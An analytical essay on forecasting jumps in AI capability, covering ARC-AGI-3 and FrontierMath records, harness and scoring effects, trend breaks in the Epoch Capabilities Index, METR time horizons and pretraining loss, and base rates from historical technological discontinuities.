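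They put the best verified ARC-AGI-3 score at launch at 0.51%. The next two major releases set no record: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16%, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. All these scores come from the foundation's standard setup.

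| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | −5.27 | |
| Early June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 | 1.09 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | −2.47 | 1.71 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 | 1.63 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 | 1.36 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 1.32 | 0.81 |

The largest step in this series accounts for about a quarter of the total gain of 6.6 log-odds, and the three middle steps are similar in size. Someone who saw only the March and November scores would have mistaken five quick steps for one very large jump.

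Still, the steps are much larger than Erdil and Sevilla's fit predicts. The fit gives an average total of about 1.3 log-odds for the first five improvements, a fifth of the actual total. Four of the five steps were more than 7.4 times their predicted medians, which would happen in about one in fifty records under the model. A run like this would be extremely unlikely even with the differences between benchmarks that the model includes.

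There are several possible reasons. The older data came largely from published papers, each of which might add one refinement to an existing method, while a frontier company now releases a whole new model that combines many. ARC-AGI-3 scores also started close to zero, where log-odds magnify small gains, so the rise to 1.5% counted as 1.09 log-odds but was only one percentage point. Both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 also attract attention partly because scores on them rose so fast. A fair test of the statistical model would use every benchmark launched after 2021, including those on which scores hardly moved.

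A large gain on one benchmark may also not extend to others. Claude Opus 5 almost quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, but its 90.4% on the previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, was only competitive with earlier leaders. That test had little room left for improvement, but The Decoder reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains, and calls it plausible that Anthropic used targeted training data.

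### The same model in a different setup

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it, known as the harness. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness determines what information carries over from one action to the next. The foundation's standard harness lets a model save notes for later actions. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories.

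At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The difference is 3.7 log-odds, more than twice as large as any step between records in the table. Lowering the reasoning effort to medium reduced the score on the standard harness to 38.6%.

OpenAI had made the same point in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could retain its reasoning and compact its history. In the official harness, the model lost its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a technical setup along with a model. The foundation replied that comparisons are fair only if all models run under standard conditions.

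Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program, test it and plan with it. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This selection inflates the total somewhat but cannot account for most of the 82-point gain.

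Mixing these results with the standard series would create a false jump in a record of model progress alone. The jump is still real as a measure of what AI can do in practice, because anyone with access to the model can build a better harness. It would also be hard to predict from past records, since the model already had the ability but the existing scores did not reflect it.

FrontierMath's setup changed as well. In November 2025, after models began to run out of tokens (small units of text), Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold. It tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on OpenAI's website because of technical obstacles. Anyone who ignores such changes when compiling a series of records will attribute their effects to the models.

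The interval between measurements can have a similar effect. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's annual competition on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Because the series has only one result a year, this rise appears as a single jump of 3.5 log-odds, even if many smaller advances produced it.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the "mirage" debate

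Even with a fixed test and harness, the scoring rule can make gradual progress look sudden. FrontierMath awards one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a partial solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and any mistake ruins the answer. If the chance of getting a step right rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 11% to 60%. For a problem with 20 steps, it rises from 1% to 36%.

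Such effects are central to the debate about "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent in smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Critics called many of them a mirage because the same performance often improves smoothly when scored on a graded scale. Alpay and Alakkad (2026) try to reconcile the two accounts in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*.

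They consider a model whose confidence in the right answer falls short of certainty by c/S^r, a gap that shrinks as the model's scale S grows. The confidence reaches a threshold h when S is [c/(1 − h)]^(1/r). If an answer has k parts and all must be right, the necessary scale grows by a factor of k^(1/r). With r at 0.5, an answer with ten parts would need 100 times the scale. The score therefore stays low for longer and then appears to jump, even though the model's confidence rises smoothly.

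Alpay and Alakkad also tested a group of current language models on tasks with several parts. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system passed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly across the group. But they do not conclude that every jump is an illusion. When they gave models feedback from an automatic checker, the threshold that the metric had created disappeared, but a real weakness in arithmetic remained.

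Converting scores to log-odds does not remove this distortion. In the example above, the success rate on a single step rises by 1.6 log-odds, while the score rises by 2.5 on 10-step problems and by 3.9 on 20-step problems. If the old Tier 4 problems had all taken 10 such steps, the rise from 6.25% to 37.5% would mean an improvement from 76% to 91% on each step. That improvement is 1.1 log-odds, half the log-odds gain in the overall score. The true number of steps is unknown and surely varies, so this calculation shows only how much the scoring rule could matter.

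Whether to use a graded score or an exact one depends on the purpose of the forecast. A graded score better predicts when the next threshold will be crossed, because it moves before the exact score does. But a mathematician has little use for a proof with one fatal error, and software may fail because of one bad line. In those cases the exact score is closer to what matters, and its jumps have real consequences even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

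After these corrections, the two benchmarks show a series of large steps in quick succession, but no clear capability jump. ARC-AGI-3 is the stronger evidence, because its scores on the standard harness rose from under 1% to 79% within eight months, even without counting the higher scores from other harnesses. A forecast based on Erdil and Sevilla's fit would have been badly wrong about total progress on ARC-AGI-3, even though no step was unusually large compared with those around it.

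### GPT-4's year at the top

The time between records can provide information that their sizes do not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports how long each model led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the longest lead, roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest as of July 2026, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

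This is the opposite of the pattern for random draws, in which the waits between records lengthen. It also fits poorly with records that arrive at random at a constant average rate. About 28 months remained between the end of GPT-4's year in the lead and July 2026. No lead in that time lasted much longer than three months, so there must have been at least eight leaders, with an average lead of three and a half months at most. At a constant rate, the longest wait typically exceeds the second-longest by about one average wait. GPT-4's lead exceeded the second-longest by almost nine months, and the chance of so large a difference at a constant rate is no more than about one in ten.

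A model can lead the index for a long time because it was a large improvement over earlier models or because its rivals improved slowly. If rivals improve at a steady pace, a model that is four times as far ahead leads for four times as long, and GPT-4's long lead would make it the largest jump in the history of the index. But fewer companies were training models of that size in 2023, so slow progress by rivals could explain the lead without any unusual jump.

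Record margins would help to separate the two explanations, and recent ones have been small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 still led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164, so which model held the record depended on which benchmarks the index combined.

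## Changes of pace in overall measures of AI capability

A single benchmark usually covers only a year or two of progress, so it can't show whether AI as a whole is speeding up. An index such as the ECI can cover several years and help distinguish a capability jump from a lasting change in the trend's slope. This matters for forecasting because a jump adds a fixed amount to later forecasts, while a steeper slope adds an amount that grows every year.

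### How the index puts models on one scale

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assume that each model m has a single capability C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope s_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = 1/(1 + exp[−s_b (C_m − D_b)])

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit more capable scores 73%, and one a full unit more capable scores 88%. The log-odds of the predicted score are s_b (C_m − D_b), so equal gains in capability bring equal gains in log-odds on any one benchmark.

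Few models have scores on every benchmark, but the equation can still place models A, B and C on one scale if A and B share an easy benchmark and B and C share a hard one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They chose the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the team gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

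On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The published ECI rescales this so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily over time. Capability still rose in a roughly straight line, with the best models gaining about 0.55 units (13 ECI points) a year. The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

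### Searching for a breakpoint

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues focus on frontier models and fit a trend with one slope before some date and another after it, estimating the date as well as the slopes. They report an acceleration if the second slope is more than twice the first.

On the real data, the best date for a change in slope was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before that date and 0.689 (about 16 points) after it. The ratio is 1.95, just below the search's threshold for reporting an acceleration.

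Ho and colleagues also tested the search on artificial data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the search detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, whereas the size of the acceleration made little difference. When the data contained no acceleration, the search still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

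With so many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of an acceleration. Even if the search never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the search to prompt further investigation.

They also tested whether a straight line would have forecast the change. Extrapolating the frontier from the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They picked that date as the hardest case because later that month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier afterwards in their data was a reasoning model.

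By September 2024, five months after the estimated breakpoint, only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set new records, and two records are far too few to estimate a new slope. The fit can date the change to April 2024 only because it includes models from 2025.

### A kink or a jump

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes for the trend. The simplest was one straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed one breakpoint. The other five were curves that steepen over time, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

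Epoch AI fitted each shape to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This method favours shapes that forecast well over those that only fit past data. Epoch AI applied it to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks.

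Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the first three measures. Several of the steepening curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. These curves are hard to tell apart over six months, but their long-range forecasts differ enormously.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, although only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

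Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the trend on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when the reasoning model o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. On this reading, capability jumped by 4.7 points, about nine months of progress at the old pace, and then also grew faster.

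The jump may explain why the breakpoint search produced a date in April. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A trend whose two segments have to meet cannot represent a jump, so its bend tends to come before the jump.

Even the first reasoning models were not clearly outside the old trend. o1-mini scored 136.6, when the upper limit of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval around the older line was about 137.7. The first score well outside the interval was o1's 142.7 in December, when the upper limit was 139.2. Epoch AI drew the older line afterwards, using models up to February 2025, so a forecaster working in 2024 would have had a different interval. No forecaster could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed.

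### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures AI progress by how long tasks take people. It times people on software tasks and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a chosen chance of success, usually 50%.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but it had only six data points. A later update supported this, with the time horizon of recent models doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR therefore noticed a possible change early, but only after it had begun.

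Estimates of the increase in pace differ. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in doubling time from seven months to four, which is a 75% increase in pace. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 40% increase, starting in October 2024. The figures of seven and 3.5 months imply that the pace doubled.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed, changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but a constant factor shifts a line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but this possibility has not been tested.

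A distorted scale could also create a false change of pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

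Under Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 has one of about 46 minutes. Frontier models therefore crossed most of the range below 30 minutes, where doublings are easier, between March 2023 and December 2024. This may account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. Later doublings were above 30 minutes, so they were not easier in this way.

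### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

In a review of Anthropic that ran from August to October 2026, METR looked for an acceleration using AECI, the company's own version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the change of pace. Different methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical error. METR's broader judgement was that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

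METR thought AI's contribution to research might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the attribution.

Here too, a jump could account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit a jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This differs from the jump METR had argued against, which had no change of slope.

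The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026. In this account, the apparent industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's did not speed up. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, but OpenAI's did not double again. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, could explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI.

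If a training method caused the change, each company's rate of progress might double once and then stay at the new level. If the cause is AI doing more of the research, the rate could keep rising as the models improve. The Anthropic data cover only about a year after the change, which is too short to distinguish a one-time increase from a continuing one.

### Pretraining loss

Developers can measure a language model without benchmarks by using its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

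In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one breakpoint to these losses. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

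In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the obvious explanation for the steeper slope is a delayed catch-up. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its founders described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The failures would have made the old slope too shallow, and the backlog would have made the new slope temporarily too steep. gw does not claim to have proved this, but if it is right, extrapolating from the new slope would badly overestimate future progress.

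Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in reply. He writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 ECI points a year, that gap equals about 19 months of progress.

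The change of 2024 therefore shows up in the ECI but not in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the opposite happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but the ECI and METR's new index, the MCI, did not. A sudden change in one measure is thus a poor guide to when another will change. METR's hypothesis is that the measures diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

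### How late the changes came to light

| Measure | Faster pace from | New pace relative to old | First public analysis cited here | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' scale | April 2024 | 1.95 times | December 2025 | 20 months |
| METR's time horizon | During 2024 | 1.4 to 2 times | March 2025, as a possibility | Up to 14 months |
| Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times | November 2026 | 13 months |
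| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times | November 2026 | 9 months |

None of these analyses forecast the change it described. The delays overstate how long people took to notice the changes, because company staff could see internal results sooner and publication takes time. They are still much longer than the two to three months in Ho and colleagues' simulations. Those simulations measured how soon a program could detect a change once it had the scores, so they exclude the time researchers spend collecting data and deciding whether to believe the result.

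Linear extrapolations were more accurate when the pace of improvement held steady. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected a capability of about 4.4 units for October 2028. Their line gives roughly 161 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models released up to that June, gives 165.3 for 3 September. GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scored 166 on a slightly later version of the index.

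Even then, records came at uneven intervals. No model set a record between 9 June and mid-August, while Epoch AI's line rose by 2.5 points. Someone watching only the records might have suspected a slowdown shortly before GPT-6 Astra brought the frontier back to the line.

Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the present trend will continue without another change like the one in 2024.

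### Gaps in the public data

Forecasters could in principle predict a change of pace from its causes, such as faster growth in training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026 to check whether the public data would allow this. Estimates of training compute exist for 43 of the systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven have both.

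The missing data differ between open-weight and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained model, have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lack compute estimates, including all those released in 2026. Nobody can tell from these data whether a recent jump was surprising for the compute used, because the recent frontier models lack compute estimates.

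Most of the capability data also come from METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). The effective number of sources, which accounts for their unequal shares, is below two. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results, so they are much weaker evidence of a change than 52 independent measurements would be.

Revising a test can also change the measured pace of progress. For seven systems with scores on both versions of METR's time-horizon test, Costa regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on that of the old. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390; a slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. At the central estimate, a tenfold improvement on the old version becomes a 16-fold improvement on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months.

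Joining the two series without a correction would therefore add an apparent acceleration of about 20% caused only by the change of test. It would also make the tail look heavier. If ratios between horizons followed a power law with an alpha of 3 on the old version, alpha would be about 2.5 on the new one.

Costa compared another pair of tests, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, close to the slope of 1 expected from a simple shift, but 1.31 in raw scores. With so few shared systems, the comparisons could reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. The audit covers a selected sample, so its percentages do not describe all AI systems, but the missing links are a problem for anyone using the same public records.

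### Fitting a tail to the index

The ECI has better coverage, and its records provide the margins needed to fit a tail. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch AI's data contain 17 improvements on the overall record, with a median of 2.0 points. The two largest, 6.6 points for o1-mini and 6.0 for o1, make up 35% of the total gain.

Eight of the steps exceed 2 points. A power law fitted to them has an alpha of 2.2, with a standard error of 0.8. Under this fit, a step above 2 points has about a 1 in 150 chance of reaching 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Under an exponential tail fitted to the same eight steps, the chance is about 1 in 190,000. Eight observations, far fewer than the 50 that Clauset and colleagues suggest, are not enough to show which tail is right.

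The answer also depends on whether o1-mini and o1 marked a one-time move to a new kind of model. If they did, an analyst should leave them out of a forecast for the present trend, which raises alpha to 4.4 and lowers the chance to about 1 in 27,000. But if similar changes can happen again, these two steps are the most relevant observations in the data. No statistical test on 17 steps can decide between these interpretations.

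In Epoch AI's earlier data, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points above GPT-3.5. This is the largest step, and it supports the idea that GPT-4's long lead began with an unusual jump. Including it lowers alpha to 1.8 and raises the chance of a 20-point step to about 1 in 67. But the two models' 90% intervals overlap widely, so the size of the step is very uncertain. Even Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, three times the median step. Subtracting one model's score from another's may partly cancel the errors they share, but the separate intervals aren't enough to calculate by how much.

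The type of tail changes again if the forecast is of time horizons. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, each ECI point multiplies the horizon by about 1.17. If steps in ECI had an exponential tail and averaged 2.1 points, the ratios between successive horizons would follow a power law with an alpha of about 3.

Estimating how often the slope changes is harder still. Ho and colleagues searched for only one break and found their best candidate in about four years of data. If breaks occurred at random at a constant average rate, one break in four years would give a 95% interval for that rate from about one break every 160 years to 1.4 breaks a year.

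## Sudden jumps in the history of other technologies

AI's record is too short to show how often large jumps occur, but many older technologies have records going back a century or more. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has searched these records for sudden progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the largest collection of such cases. The group meant it to provide a base rate, a starting estimate that forecasters can adjust with evidence specific to AI.

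### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. They offered a bounty, asked on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for metrics with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. About 50 suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished.

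They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / (earlier yearly rate) − years since the old record

Because of the last term, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once does not count as a jump. Metrics that start from zero need separate treatment. As AI Impacts points out, the number of scooters a new brand has made goes from zero to one on the first day of production, and the formula would treat this as infinitely many years of progress.

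Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, illustrate the calculation. The first known superconductor, found in 1911, was mercury, which works only below 4.2 kelvin (K). The record temperature for superconductivity then rose by an average of 0.41 K a year, to about 35 K in 1986. In 1987 a new ceramic compound raised it to about 93 K. This 58 K gain equals 141 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a jump of 140 years after subtracting the year that had passed.

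The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If the record had been growing by a constant percentage, the rate from 1911 to 1986 would be 2.9% a year, and the same discovery would be a jump of only 34 years. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. On a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier warships better, it was 11 to 13 years ahead.

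In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found the same problem in the times people took to travel round the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit is one year ahead of a straight-line trend in travel time but 27.5 years ahead of a trend in its logarithm. The logarithm is the better choice here because the straight line would eventually have predicted negative travel times, but the right choice is often less obvious.

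Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, reports that the AI Impacts team disagreed about the purpose of such measurements. One aim is to describe how progress happened, and another is to find out how well someone at the time could have predicted it. A curve chosen with hindsight can describe the progress and still make a jump look more predictable than it was.

### Why the counts differ

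AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is worth at least a century of earlier progress, and "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear break from an established trend rather than from one that was already noisy or sparse. The project's totals vary depending on which of these labels it applies and whether it counts jumps or the events that caused them.

| Type of jump | Jumps | Events that caused them | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
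|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 63 | 20 |
| A century or more | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| A century or more, robust | 14 | 10 | 12 |

The main result of *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is the ten events in the last row. Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and the other 48 caused jumps that weren't robust. (Grace gives 37 trends in the introduction and 38 in the summary. The statistics use 38.) An older version of the tally, quoted in a comment on *AI Impacts historic trends in technological progress*, had 68 jumps, 37 of them large.

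Ten events caused 14 jumps because some broke several related trends. The Pyramid of Djoser broke three trends in the height of structures. The *Great Eastern* broke two in ship size, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight broke two in the speed of crossing the ocean. The other seven broke one trend each: two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German weapon of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the new superconductor.

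About a third of the trends contained a large robust jump, but AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The researchers picked trends because someone suspected a jump in them, so an arbitrary trend is less likely to contain one. The bound is loose partly because they examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

Grace does not establish how the sizes of jumps are distributed, which we need to know to estimate the tail. The published counts allow a crude estimate. If 88 jumps exceed ten years and 39 exceed a hundred, a power law through both points has an alpha of 0.35. It predicts about 17 jumps of a thousand years or more, and the project's case summaries describe roughly that many.

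An alpha that low would make the average jump infinite, but it is low partly because jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the tallest structures took 7,000 years to grow from five metres to 13. At that rate, the next 49.5 metres would have taken 43,000 years. When earlier progress was almost zero, any real advance equals an enormous number of years, so we can learn little from this tail about the size of advances in metres or kelvin.

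### Thresholds and neglected features

Several of the largest jumps happened when a steadily improving technology became usable for a new purpose. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so they got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. In 1919, an aeroplane with enough range crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

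Grace argues that an observer could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, whereas a leading aircraft of 1945 flew at 288 knots. Once rockets were improving faster than aircraft, the first rocket to cross the ocean was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, which no one could have predicted from past transatlantic speeds alone.

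The number of jumps also varied with the type of metric. Sixteen of the 38 trends measured a feature of a product that was desirable but not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun, for instance, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record in Grace's data was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, so earlier engineers may have had no reason to build one.

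Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 K a year, and at that rate a gain of 58 K would have taken ten years. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards.

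### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

AI Impacts had searched for jumps, so Sempere tried a sample that nobody had chosen for that purpose. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of technological histories. Sempere read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a "big" jump.

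Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps, which gives four in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already investigated seven of the technologies in which Sempere thought a big jump was plausible, and had found jumps in three, all large and robust. Three in seven is close to Sempere's guess, though seven cases are too few to establish the proportion.

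The survey avoids one kind of selection but relies on one person's quick judgement. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) gives the reasons for each rating. Aviation counts as a big jump because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is not a measurement of progress. The transistor also counts as big, although its entry reads only "maybe". Critics objected that this transistor design was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that the cost of computing kept falling at almost the same rate when the design appeared.

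The AI Impacts researcher also pointed out that "aviation" and "robotics" are broad fields with many metrics, so each is likely to have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. The 24% is therefore too high for any single metric. Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless, because someone with enough hindsight can usually find a measure on which an event looks gradual, even if it surprised most of the world.

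### From counts to a yearly rate

The simplest yearly rate is the number of jumps divided by the number of years observed. AI Impacts calculated this for each trend and averaged the results, which gave 0.1% a year for large robust jumps. Averaging only the trends that had such a jump gives 0.2%. Pooling the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, because trends with thousands of years of sparse data then dominate. For example, if one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 4,900 years, the average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but the pooled rate is 0.04%.

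Sempere started from waiting times instead. Excluding printing, the technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to reach their first, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. Sempere converted this to a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that ever have a jump. Multiplying by the share of technologies that have one, rounded to 10%, gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

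The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the 88-year average leaves out technologies that haven't yet had a big jump. The 11 waits in that average add up to 969 years. The 38 technologies without a big jump add roughly 8,600 years, counted from their start dates in Sempere's database to 2020. Eleven jumps in about 9,500 years is a rate of 0.12% a year. If only a third of the jumps are large and robust, the rate is 0.04% a year.

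The number of metrics matters at least as much as the choice of rate. If each of k independent metrics has a yearly chance p of a jump, the chance that at least one jumps in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

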